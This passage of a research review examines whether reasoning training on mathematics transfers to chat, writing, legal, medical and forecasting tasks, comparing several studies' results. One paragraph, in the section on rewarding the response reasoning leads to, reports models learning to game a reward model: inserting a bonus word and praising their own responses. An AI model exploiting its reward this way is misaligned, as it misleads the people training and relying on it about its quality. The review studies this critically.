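| Many subjects, checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a checker raised a model's AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9%, but training on chat requests with a reward model raised it to 61.2%. The chat-trained model also nearly matched the mathematics-trained one on MATH500, at 79.2% against 79.8%. The AlpacaEval gain from mathematics is therefore weaker evidence for a general skill than it seems on its own.

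More training on checkable problems doesn't seem to close the gap in conversation. General-Reasoner-4B, which trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval. The model trained on mathematics with a checker reached 27.2% a third of the way through its run and gained less than three points after that. Over the same period, the chat-trained model rose from 42.4% to 61.2%.

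Yin and colleagues conclude that large gains in conversation require a reward model, but their table suggests that the choice of prompts matters even more. Replacing the checker with the reward model on the same mathematics problems raised AlpacaEval by only 4.4 points and Arena-Hard by 1.6. Keeping the reward model but switching from mathematics to chat requests added another 26.9 points on AlpacaEval. Training with a reward model can improve tact only if some responses are more tactful than others, and solutions to the same equation hardly differ in tact. The main drawback of a checker may therefore be that a developer can't use it on requests where responses do differ in tact, such as the tenant's letter to the landlord.

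Training on chat requests probably improves mathematics because the base model already has most of the ability, which is also why logic puzzles can help. Training on just 1,000 chat requests raised MATH500 to 76.4% and HumanEval to 83.5%. Yin and colleagues argue that the model's reasoning improved, because reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to 20.0% while formatting errors were rare throughout. However, they counted responses that got stuck repeating themselves as reasoning errors, so part of the improvement could come from the model learning to finish its answers.

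After a statistical adjustment for response length and formatting, the chat-trained model still led the mathematics-trained one on Arena-Hard by 77.0% to 62.8%, so longer or more heavily formatted responses don't fully explain its advantage in conversation.

The reward model and the judge may also favor the same kinds of responses, which is harder to rule out. Yin and colleagues tried two smaller reward models and got similar results, but all three reward models were trained on the same preference data. They also had a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, grade three of the models. With this judge, the chat-trained model scored 21.9% on AlpacaEval and the mathematics-trained one 8.9%. The chat-trained model still led, but by 13 points instead of 31. They did not have people compare the responses.

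The experiment also doesn't cover very long reasoning. Yin and colleagues didn't use a thinking mode and limited responses to 3,072 tokens during training, though the limits were higher in the tests.

### Untuned and tuned starting models

Bhaskar and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about mathematics. They report that models trained on mathematics scored 10 to 25 points lower than their own models on average over four tests of chat and creative writing, but the gaps in their results range from 5 to 46 points, depending on the models compared. Three of the four mathematics-trained models had also learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions. Only one, SimpleRL-Zoo, had learned by reinforcement learning with a checker.

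SimpleRL-Zoo is the most useful comparison because Bhaskar and colleagues also tested several other models built on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | WildBench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard v2 | Creative writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −65.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 39.1 | −5.1 |
| Mathematics, checker (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 4.9 | 35.4 | 8.5 | 53.2 | 25.5 |
| Alibaba's instruction-tuned model | 22.2 | 37.1 | 10.0 | 49.8 | 29.8 |
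| Chat, reward model, no chain of thought | 13.4 | 48.4 | 8.8 | 50.7 | 30.3 |
| Chat, reward model, chain of thought | 22.2 | 54.0 | 10.8 | 54.0 | 35.3 |

(WildBench scores run from −100 to 100. For the last row, the paper prints an average of 30.2, but the four scores average 35.3.)

The mathematics-trained model scores about 30 points higher than the base model and about 4 points lower than Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Its AlpacaEval gain, from 4.5 to 35.4, is also close to the one Yin and colleagues found. The two studies therefore agree fairly well about the effect of mathematics training. Their conclusions differ because Yin and colleagues started from an untuned base model, while Bhaskar and colleagues compared mathematics-trained models with models trained for chat.

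The mathematics-trained model did slightly better than the instruction-tuned one at creative writing and fell furthest behind it on WildBench. But different developers trained the two models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the mathematics training.

Practice in mathematics teaches an untuned model to answer the question and stop, which may account for much of its early gain in conversation. In Yin and colleagues' study, 25.6% of the base model's Arena-Hard responses ran until they hit the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after practice on mathematics with a checker. A response that doesn't end on its own will lose to almost any competent one, however well it is written.

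A better test starts from a model that can already respond to requests. Yin and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Bhaskar and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 6,000 example responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, each preceded by a plan. They then trained copies of that model on mathematics with a checker, on chat requests with a reward model, or on a mixture of the two.

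| Starting model and test | Before | Mathematics, checker | Chat, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AlpacaEval | 20.8 | 23.3 | 35.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 26.0 | 27.2 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT, AlpacaEval | 29.7 | 28.5 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT, WildBench | −1.6 | −1.8 | 38.1 |

Training on mathematics barely changed either model's conversational ability, while similar amounts of training on chat requests greatly improved it. This is the most direct evidence that open-ended tasks need their own training signal.

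This is still a small test. Both models are small Llama models, and they didn't learn much mathematics. One model's MATH500 score rose from 43.6% to 46.8%, and the other's rose from 18.8% to 24.7%. A model that learned more might transfer more.

### Rewarding the response that reasoning leads to

Reasoning can still help with conversation when a reward model scores the response. In all six matched pairs that Bhaskar and colleagues trained with GRPO, the model that wrote a chain of thought averaged 3.3 to 8.2 points higher on the three chat tests.

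Telling an ordinary model to think first didn't have the same effect. When Bhaskar and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to plan its responses, its WildBench score fell from 16.3 to −14.5. The useful chains of thought were also fairly short. One of the trained 8B models scored 38.1 on WildBench with an average of about 260 tokens of reasoning. Cutting its reasoning off before 128 tokens lowered the score to 23.5, and making the model reason past 512 tokens raised the score to 42.7.

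The results for creative writing were less consistent. When trained with GRPO, the Llama-3.1-8B model with a chain of thought scored 80.9, while its counterpart without one scored 84.2. The version with reasoning also scored lower when Bhaskar and colleagues tried two other reward models, and when they trained on pairs of better and worse responses with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). With PPO, however, it scored higher, at 81.9 against 71.3. Reasoning raised scores by 0.7 to 4.8 points in the other five GRPO pairs. The test uses only 96 story chapters and a single model judge, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

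In a blind comparison on 50 WildBench prompts, human graders preferred the Llama-3.1-8B model with a chain of thought to the matching model without one 62% of the time. With so few prompts, the standard error is about seven points, so this result only modestly supports the model judges' verdict.

Bhaskar and colleagues also used a language model to compare how their best model planned responses before and after reinforcement learning. Before training, their model tended to lay out sections and subsections in order and work through a checklist. Afterward, it listed the constraints first, grouped related ideas and went back to revise earlier parts of the plan. When planning a tenant's letter, for example, it might list at the start that the landlord has to remain willing to renew the lease. The change fits the view that training alters which strategies a model uses, although training may also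 have improved how well the model carries them out.

Models can also learn bad habits from a reward model. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this by adding a bonus for any response that contained the word "absolutely". After 70 training steps, 96% of responses from the model with a chain of thought contained the word, compared with 19% from the model without one. By step 100, both were at about 95%. Even without the bonus, the share of responses that praised themselves (calling themselves comprehensive, for example) rose by about 22 percentage points with reasoning and 11 without it. The reward model apparently gave such responses higher scores, although self-praise doesn't make a response more useful.

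### Rubrics and reference answers

One alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular request, which a model judge checks one by one. Another is to compare the response with a good example. The simplest version uses BLEU, a machine translation measure that counts overlapping word sequences, but a good letter can share few phrases with the example.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, look for the important content of the example instead of its exact wording. A language model picks out the key points a response should cover and a few keywords for each, which together make up about 15% of the example. During training, a program lists the keywords in the order they appear in the example and in the new response. If $K_z^m$ and $K_y^m$ are those lists for key point $m$, the content reward over $M$ key points is

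$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{len}(\text{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m))}{\max(\text{len}(K_z^m), \text{len}(K_y^m))}.$$

LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of keywords that appears in both lists in the same order, allowing gaps.

Suppose the example letter describes the fault with the keywords "boiler", "three weeks", "promised" and "repair", in that order, and the new letter has "boiler", "repair" and "three weeks". The longest common subsequence has two keywords and the longer list has four, so the new letter scores 0.5 for the fault. If it also covers the tenant's requests perfectly, its content reward is (0.5 + 1)/2, or 0.75. Mentioning the boiler five more times would lengthen its list to eight keywords and cut the score for the fault to 0.25. This penalty matters because when Jiang and colleagues rewarded only the share of keywords present, the model learned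 to write very long responses and did much worse.

They average this with a style reward, which comes from short programs that check things like length and formatting. In a comparison on Qwen2.5-3B-Base, most of the methods used the same number of prompts:

| Training | Prompts | Average on five open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 9.6 |
| Random rewards | 10,000 | 11.0 |
| BLEU | 10,000 | 23.8 |
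| Imitation of the examples (SFT) | 10,000 | 26.7 |
| Rubric judge | 10,000 | 28.3 |
| Reward model | 10,000 | 28.8 |
| Keywords and style | 10,000 | 31.1 |
| Imitation of the examples (SFT) | 100,000 | 30.5 |

Random rewards barely helped, so continued training alone can't explain the gains. The keyword method beat the reward model by 2.3 points, but nearly three-quarters of that came from two of the five tests, IFEval and FollowBench, which measure whether a model follows explicit instructions. The other three measure general chat, and none measures creative writing. The results are good evidence that the method helps a model include what a request asks for, but there is little evidence here that it improves prose.

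The keyword reward also reflects the judgment of the model that wrote the examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. If the example letter asks for a rent reduction, a letter that leaves this out to protect the lease renewal will lose marks, even if leaving it out is wiser. Jiang and colleagues used three examples per request to allow for some variety, but this raised the average by only 0.4 points over a single example.

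Bhaskar and colleagues report a much larger advantage for reward models over rubrics. Their model, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged 48.3 on the four chat and writing tests, compared with 32.1 for a model that another group trained from the same base using checklists. But Bhaskar's group also trained its model on examples from Gemini and had it reason before responding. Jiang and colleagues kept the rest of the training the same in their comparison, and the rubric judge and the reward model were only half a point apart.

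Imitating examples of conversation can also make a model worse. When Yin and colleagues trained their base model on 5,000 conversations from the UltraChat collection, its Arena-Hard score fell from 26.5% to 12.6% and its MATH500 score from 71.6% to 46.2%.

### Training on mathematics and conversation together

A developer might still hesitate to add open-ended practice if it cost the model some of its mathematics. All three studies tested an even mixture, with a checker for the mathematics and another reward for the rest:

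| Starting model and test | Mathematics only | Half and half | Open-ended only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH500 | 79.8 | 81.0 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AlpacaEval | 29.9 | 46.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base, six mathematics tests | 51.9 | 51.9 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base, five open-ended tests | 22.6 | 30.7 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT, MATH500 | 24.7 | 24.0 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT, AlpacaEval | 28.5 | 39.0 | 52.3 |

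(The Qwen3 results come from Yin and colleagues, the Qwen2.5 results from Jiang and colleagues and the Llama results from Bhaskar and colleagues.)

Replacing half the mathematics training with open-ended requests lowered mathematics scores little, if at all. The largest drop, 0.7 points on MATH500, is smaller than the two-point difference Yin and colleagues found on that test between two runs with the same settings.

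Conversation suffered in two of the three mixtures, by about 13 to 15 points on AlpacaEval. In Yin and colleagues' study, the model seems to have done worse because it got less chat practice. It scored 46.5% with the mixture and 46.4% after training on 3,000 chat requests without mathematics, which gave it about the same amount of chat practice. Less practice doesn't fully explain the result for Llama, which scored 48.5% after training on about 4,000 chat requests alone and 39.0% with the mixture. In Llama's case, practice in mathematics may have interfered with learning to converse.

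Yin and colleagues also trained models on mathematics and chat in sequence, which doubled the total amount of practice. The model trained on mathematics first reached 83.2% on MATH500, the best score of any of their 4B models. In either order, the models scored about 80% on Arena-Hard, as good as with chat practice alone, but only around 50% on AlpacaEval, about 10 points lower than with chat practice alone. The two tests are meant to measure much the same thing but gave different results, so it is hard to say whether the added mathematics made the models worse at conversation.

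## Law, medicine and other professional work

A lawyer helping a tenant with the boiler problem has to get the law right, notice which facts matter and decide how hard to press the landlord, as well as write a good letter. General chat tests measure these skills poorly, so some researchers have asked lawyers, doctors and other professionals to set the tasks, write the marking schemes or grade the results. Most of these studies compare finished AI models. A few change only how long a model reasons, and one study in medicine changes what the model is rewarded for.

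### A trial with law students

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which law students used OpenAI's o1-preview, a legal research product called Vincent AI, or no AI. Vincent AI supplies ready-made prompts and bases its answers on legal sources it looks up, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

Needham's *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (2025) describes the design. The 127 students came from the universities of Michigan and Minnesota. The researchers consulted working lawyers on the six assignments, which included an email to a client, a legal memo, a contract and an analysis of a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit). Each student did two assignments under each condition, arranged at random. If every student finished, there were 254 pieces of work per condition, or about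 42 for each assignment. The researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism.

LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) gives the main results from the working paper, all relative to students without AI except the last row:

| Measure | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, where significant | 10–28% | 8–15% |
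| Time saved, on five of six assignments | 12–28% | 14–37% |
| Gain in productivity | 34–140% | 38–115% |
| Hallucinations (invented facts or sources), total | 11 | 3 |

Both tools improved overall quality on four of the six assignments, mainly by making the work clearer, better organized and more professional. On three assignments, o1-preview also improved the legal analysis. The evidence on accuracy was mixed. Accuracy clearly improved only with o1-preview on the complaint, where students had to analyze a single document they were given. Neither tool improved the quality of the non-disclosure agreement.

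Persuasive letters were among the assignments with the largest productivity gains, which is encouraging for the tenant. But there were 11 hallucinations in about 254 pieces of work, or roughly one for every 23, and a letter that cites a nonexistent housing law could hurt the tenant's case. Students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI.

The productivity figures are hard to interpret. If o1-preview raised quality by 28% and cut the time by 28% on the same assignment, quality per hour would rise by 78% (1.28/0.72 − 1), the most those two ranges allow. The 140% must therefore come from a different calculation, perhaps an average of individual ratios in which a few very fast students count heavily. The abstract of the working paper, also called *AI-Powered Lawyering*, gives the same ranges as LawNext, but the published version gives 50% to 130% for the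 two tools together.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that access to o1-preview helped these students. The study doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because no group used an ordinary chatbot such as GPT-4o. The researchers say reasoning models differ "in kind" from GPT-4, but they base this on earlier studies of GPT-4, which found little improvement in quality. A direct comparison on the same assignments would have been much more convincing.

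### Law exams with and without long reasoning

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni et al., 2025) tested reasoning models and ordinary models on the same questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. The main test has 2,541 questions that require a written answer. A good answer identifies the legal issue, states the rule and applies it to the facts. Each question has a reference answer, so it isn't fully open-ended, but a program can't mark an essay by matching it to the reference.

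Three language models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B) grade each answer, and only the lowest score counts, which limits the advantage a model might get from a lenient grader in its own family. Two researchers with doctoral-level legal training wrote the grading instructions, which penalize invented citations and departures from the structure of the professor's answer.

To check the grading, three legal experts independently marked 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their marks differed by 1.95 points on average. Fan and colleagues then compared each expert's marks, and those of the model judges, with the average of the other two experts. The model judges came closer to that average than the expert did on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers. This is a good result, but a grader can do well on this test by avoiding extreme marks. Fifty answers are also too few to show whether the model judges favor the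 way reasoning models write.

Several pairs of models allow a comparison within one developer's products:

| Ordinary model | Score | Reasoning model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat mode | 56.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.5 | GPT-5 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54.6 | GPT-5-mini | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 43.7 | GPT-5-nano | 27.3 |

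GPT-5 had the highest score of all 35 models, nearly 13 points above GPT-4.1, but the two may differ in many ways besides reasoning. The smallest models show the opposite result. Across the study, the 17 reasoning models averaged 51.9 and the eight large ordinary models 48.7, so whether a model reasons at length is a weak predictor of its score.

The first pair is the cleanest comparison because it tests the same model in two modes. The scores differ by half a point, about the same as the standard error of each score (0.45), so reasoning before the essay made no measurable difference. But the model had already had reasoning training in both modes, so this comparison isolates the effect of longer reasoning, not of the training.

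Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 comes closer to testing the effect of training, since DeepSeek built both from the same base model. R1 scored 3.4 points higher, a difference well outside the sampling error. But R1's training also included writing and human preferences, so its lead may not be due to mathematics and code.

Results on a multiple-choice version of the exam suggest that reasoning helps more in law when questions have many answer options. Each question has five legal statements, and the model has to choose the option that correctly identifies which are true. With four options, R1 scored 57.5% and V3 58.6%. With 32 options, which cover every possible combination of true and false, R1 scored 24.9% and V3 16.0%.

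With four options, a model can often rule out the wrong ones after judging a statement or two, but with 32 it has to judge all five statements correctly. If a model judges each statement correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, it answers the question correctly with probability $p^5$. Under that assumption, the scores correspond to about 76% accuracy per statement for R1 and 69% for V3. Checking each statement in turn is similar to the methodical work that is useful in mathematics. Writing an essay also requires deciding which issues are worth discussing, and R1's advantage on essays may depend on its other training.

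### Professional tasks in 44 occupations

Law students' assignments and exam questions leave out much of what professionals do. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from people in 44 occupations. The OpenAI team started with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US economic output, then chose the occupations in them whose workers together earn the most and work mainly on a computer.

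Each task is based on real work and comes from a professional, who supplies a request, any files needed to carry it out and a finished product, such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides. These professionals had an average of 14 years of experience, and a task would take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times, and the professional who wrote it revised it in response.

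The team used 220 of the tasks for grading, five from each occupation. A professional in the same occupation sees the request, the files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, and ranks the work from best to worst. One comparison takes over an hour. Each model answered every task three times, and three people compared each response with the human expert's work, so each model's score is based on 1,980 comparisons.

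The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so this figure is a poor guide to what current models can do. The blinding was also imperfect because OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name.

Two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time. If chance agreement were 50%, Cohen's kappa would be 0.42. The low agreement could reflect mistakes by some graders, but professionals can also reasonably prefer different reports. The automatic grader agreed with people 66% of the time, a kappa of 0.32 on the same assumption, and the team doesn't recommend it as a full replacement for experts.

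The grades combine several kinds of quality. Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, and lost mainly because of formatting errors. A model could therefore score higher on this test by reasoning better about the task or just by presenting its work better.

#### More effort and more checking

To see whether reasoning helps, the team ran OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Both did better with more effort. Because this compares each model with itself, it is better evidence about reasoning than a ranking of different products. It can't show where the ability to use the extra effort came from, because each model had the same training at every effort level.

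This result differs from the DeepSeek comparison in law, where reasoning before writing an essay made almost no difference. This may be because the GDPval tasks involve more calculation and more reference files, which give a model more to check. The two comparisons also used different models and graders, which may explain part of the difference.

Another experiment suggests that a habit of checking does not automatically carry over to a new kind of work. GPT-5 often produced documents with obvious visual faults, and over half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. Researchers wrote a general prompt telling the model to check its work carefully and look at each file as an image before finishing. With this prompt, the share of runs in which it inspected its files rose from 15% to 97%, the black squares disappeared, and serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to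 64%. Its win rate with human graders rose by five percentage points.

GPT-5 could already inspect a page but usually didn't. These results fit better with the idea that training makes a strategy common on some tasks and leaves it rare on others than with the idea that training teaches a general skill. If checking were a general skill, a model that had learned to check algebra should also tend to check a slide deck. A developer can apparently fix part of this problem with a prompt.

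GDPval also leaves out part of the judgment that clients pay for. Each request is precise and contains all the necessary context, and the model can't ask questions. In a separate experiment, the model did worse with less context. A GDPval-style version of the tenant's problem would include the lease, the emails and a clear statement of what the tenant wants, but a lawyer often has to find out first whether the tenant would rather have money now or another year in the apartment.

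### Diagnosing a patient and reading a record

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an early study of reasoning models in medicine, compared o1-preview with physicians on diagnosing patients and deciding how to manage their cases. The researchers judged that the model performed better.

Comparing a model with doctors can help a hospital decide whether to use it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. A model may recognize an unusual disease because its pretraining included far more case reports than a doctor could read.

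Longer reasoning looks less helpful for reading medical records. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 language models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. They concluded that step-by-step reasoning makes an answer easier to interpret but may make it less reliable. Because they changed only the prompt for each model, their results are evidence about the effect of reasoning when answering, not the effect of training.

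The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks are different. A diagnostic case usually gives the important symptoms and test results in one description. The doctor or model then has to think of several possible diseases and check each against them. If one diagnosis leaves a fever unexplained, it makes sense to go back and try another.

Electronic health records are often long, fragmented and noisy, but answering a question about one may only require finding a statement and reporting it accurately. Suppose a nurse's note says that a patient has a cough and is taking antibiotics, and a later note says that a scan showed no pneumonia and the antibiotics are for a urinary infection. A model asked whether the patient has pneumonia only needs to find the later note. If it reasons from the cough and the antibiotics instead, it may wrongly conclude that the patient has pneumonia.

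Extra steps also give a model more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time and never corrects an error, it will get the whole chain right only 82% of the time. In diagnosis, the model can catch some errors by comparing its conclusion with the symptoms. But a misread date in a record may not conflict with anything else, so nothing prompts the model to recheck it.

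These explanations are plausible, but they need testing. An experiment could give a model the same patient cases twice, once as full records and once as doctors' summaries, and ask for a diagnosis each time. If reasoning helps with the summaries but not the records, the form of the text probably caused the earlier difference. If it helps with both, the difference more likely came from the questions.

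### Medical exams and medical advice

*HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to testing whether practice on checkable medical questions improves medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an Alibaba base model, on 10,000 multiple-choice medical questions with known answers and 10,000 open-ended medical requests based on published case reports. Each request had its own rubric.

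#### How the rubrics work

One request is for a letter referring a 28-year-old woman to a surgeon. She has an aneurysm, a weakened and swollen section of artery, in her left arm. Her kidneys don't work well, so her doctors have avoided a scan that requires an iodine dye. Her leg veins are too small to supply a graft.

The rubric gives 10 points for starting with a required sentence, 4 for addressing the surgeon properly and 8 for summarizing the case accurately. Explaining the kidney problem and its effect on the choice of scan earns 10 points, as does recommending open surgery and comparing it with the main alternative. The choice of graft material and the follow-up plan are worth 8 points each. The model loses 10 points if it invents medical history or suggests something unsafe for the kidneys.

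The positive points add up to 58. A letter that does everything except justify the graft material, but also invents an earlier operation, scores 58 − 8 − 10 = 40 points, or 69% of the maximum. A model judge decides which criteria the letter meets. This replaces one judgment about the whole letter with eight smaller ones, but the weights are still a matter of judgment. GPT-5 Chat, which wrote the requests and rubrics from the case reports, decided that a polite address is worth half as much as a plan for follow-up. Chen and colleagues then used language models to filter out unsupported or unsafe criteria. A senior medical student checked 130 of the remaining rubrics, and four failed.

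#### Changing the reward

The main test of medical advice was HealthBench, in which a model judge grades responses to health questions using rubrics that physicians wrote. Medbullets and MedXpertQA are multiple-choice exams. Chen and colleagues compared training on the questions with checkable answers, on the open-ended requests, and on both:

| Training | HealthBench | HealthBench, hard questions | Medbullets | MedXpertQA |
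|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.1 | 0.0 | 30.7 | 11.7 |
| Multiple choice, checker | 24.2 | 3.2 | 64.5 | 24.8 |
| Open-ended, rubric | 63.7 | 36.6 | 44.8 | 12.5 |
| Both | 65.4 | 39.1 | 64.0 | 24.9 |

Training on multiple-choice questions more than doubled both exam scores but raised the HealthBench score by only 2.1 points, compared with 41.6 points for training with rubrics. Both kinds of training concerned medicine, so a difference in subject can't explain the weak transfer from multiple-choice questions to medical advice. There is even less reason to expect a large improvement in medical advice from training on mathematics.

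The test has an important weakness, though, because its multiple-choice instructions asked for only the chosen option, inside a marker. A model that learns to reply with a single letter will do badly when a patient asks for advice, even if its medical reasoning has improved. Chen and colleagues also changed both the questions and the reward, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. It would have helped to train another copy to explain its reasoning at length before choosing an option, and then test it on HealthBench.

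The model trained on both the multiple-choice and rubric sets scored 1.7 points higher on HealthBench than the model trained only with rubrics, and it nearly matched the multiple-choice model on Medbullets. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the two rewards complement each other. They may be right, but the combined model also trained on twice as many examples, so the 1.7-point gain could come from the extra training.

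#### What a reward cannot teach

Each of the three training runs also used some answers from GPT-5 Chat as a teacher. The model generated eight responses to each question, and the training program added the teacher's answer only if it scored higher than all eight. Training therefore relied on the teacher most at the start and gradually stopped using it. Training on the same 20,000 examples without a teacher gave scores of 59.8 on HealthBench and 48.1 on Medbullets, so the teacher made much more difference on Medbullets.

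A small experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests why. They asked a model to name the most powerful medicine of 2026. It earned half the reward for naming "AHA-Medicine", an invented drug that appears only in the teacher's answers, and the full reward for also identifying the drug as fictitious. With reinforcement learning alone, the model failed because it never came across the name. After imitating the teacher, it learned the name but never identified the drug as fictitious.

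The same problem applies to any real medical fact that never appears in the model's own attempts, and practice in mathematics is even less likely to teach the model that fact.

Imitating the teacher wasn't enough for good advice either. The model trained only to reproduce GPT-5 Chat's answers scored 30.4 on HealthBench, while GPT-5 Chat scored 51.9. Adding reinforcement learning that rewarded response quality raised the model's score to 63.6, so it outperformed its teacher, at least on this test.

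#### Specialist and general models

Chen and colleagues then used the same method on larger models and more examples to produce the HuatuoGPT-3 series. The table compares the larger version with the model it started from and some leading general models. HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks that physicians wrote, including consultations, clinical documents and research:

| Model | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench | MedXpertQA |
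|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5 | 57.8 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.8 | 59.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 46.4 | 53.5 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (starting model) | 33.3 | 55.5 | 40.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-3-27B | 71.4 | 70.1 | 48.1 |

HuatuoGPT-3 beats GPT-6 Astra on both tests of open-ended work but trails it by 16 points on the difficult exam. Gemini has the highest exam score but a lower HealthBench score than Qwen3.8-27B. These results show that a high score on medical exams doesn't guarantee a high score for medical advice, and that direct practice can greatly improve the advice even when a model starts with strong general abilities. Because the comparisons are between products, they can't show what reasoning training contributed.

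The large gain may partly reflect a better fit with HealthBench's grading. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5 Chat a HealthBench-style example when it wrote the training rubrics. They also trained their own grader on judgments by GPT-4.1, which grades HealthBench too. A doctor checked 200 of the individual grading decisions, and agreement with the doctor, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.72 for GPT-4.1 and 0.62 for the training grader. That agreement is decent, but only one doctor took part, and the check covered whether responses met given criteria, not whether whole responses were good medical advice.

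HealthBench Professional reduces some of these concerns, because it uses a different judge (GPT-5.4) and adjusts for length. If $s$ is a response's score on a scale where 1 is full marks, and $\ell$ is its length in characters, the adjusted score is

$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - 0.0000294\,(\ell - 2000).$$

A response of 5,000 characters therefore loses about 0.088, or nearly nine points out of 100. HuatuoGPT-3 keeps its lead after this adjustment, so answer length alone doesn't explain the lead. Nobody has reported a blind comparison in which doctors choose between advice from HuatuoGPT-3 and advice from GPT-6 Astra.

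#### Practice in law and writing

Chen and colleagues also tried the method outside medicine, starting from the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained one copy on 10,000 writing tasks with rubrics and another on 10,000 multiple-choice legal questions with a checker:

| Training | WritingBench | Creative writing | LexEval (law) | LawBench (law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.7 | 23.9 | 18.6 | 41.8 |
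| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 67.4 | 41.1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with a teacher | 74.6 | 47.8 | 51.9 | 67.4 |

(The writing scores come from the copy that practiced writing, and the law scores from the copy that practiced law.)

Direct practice worked well in both fields, and a teacher's answers again brought some further improvement. As with other untuned base models, some of the early gain probably came from learning to give a usable answer. Chen and colleagues didn't report how the copy trained on law did at writing, or how the copy trained on writing did in law, so these runs provide no evidence about transfer. Writing a legal letter would be a good test for both copies, since it requires legal knowledge and tact.

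## Forecasting real events

The tenant with the broken boiler also has to estimate whether a polite letter will get it repaired within two weeks. Nobody can look up the answer yet, and a good estimate has to weigh the landlord's two broken promises against their wish to keep a paying tenant. Forecasting is a useful test of judgment because the evidence is incomplete when the forecast is made, but researchers can later score it against the outcome, without a model judge or a panel of experts. Because luck affects any single outcome, they score hundreds of forecasts at a time.

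### Accuracy and calibration

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability of event $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 that the landlord will repair the boiler scores 0.04 if the repair happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

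Forecasters get the lowest (best) score on average by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance of a repair is 80%, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.16 on average (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64), compared with 0.20 for a forecast of 1 and 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort forecasts into bins and average the gap between the forecasts in each bin and how often the events happened. Calibration doesn't measure how well a forecaster distinguishes between cases. If 40% of landlords make repairs on time, someone who says 40% about every landlord is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a prompt landlord from a slow one.

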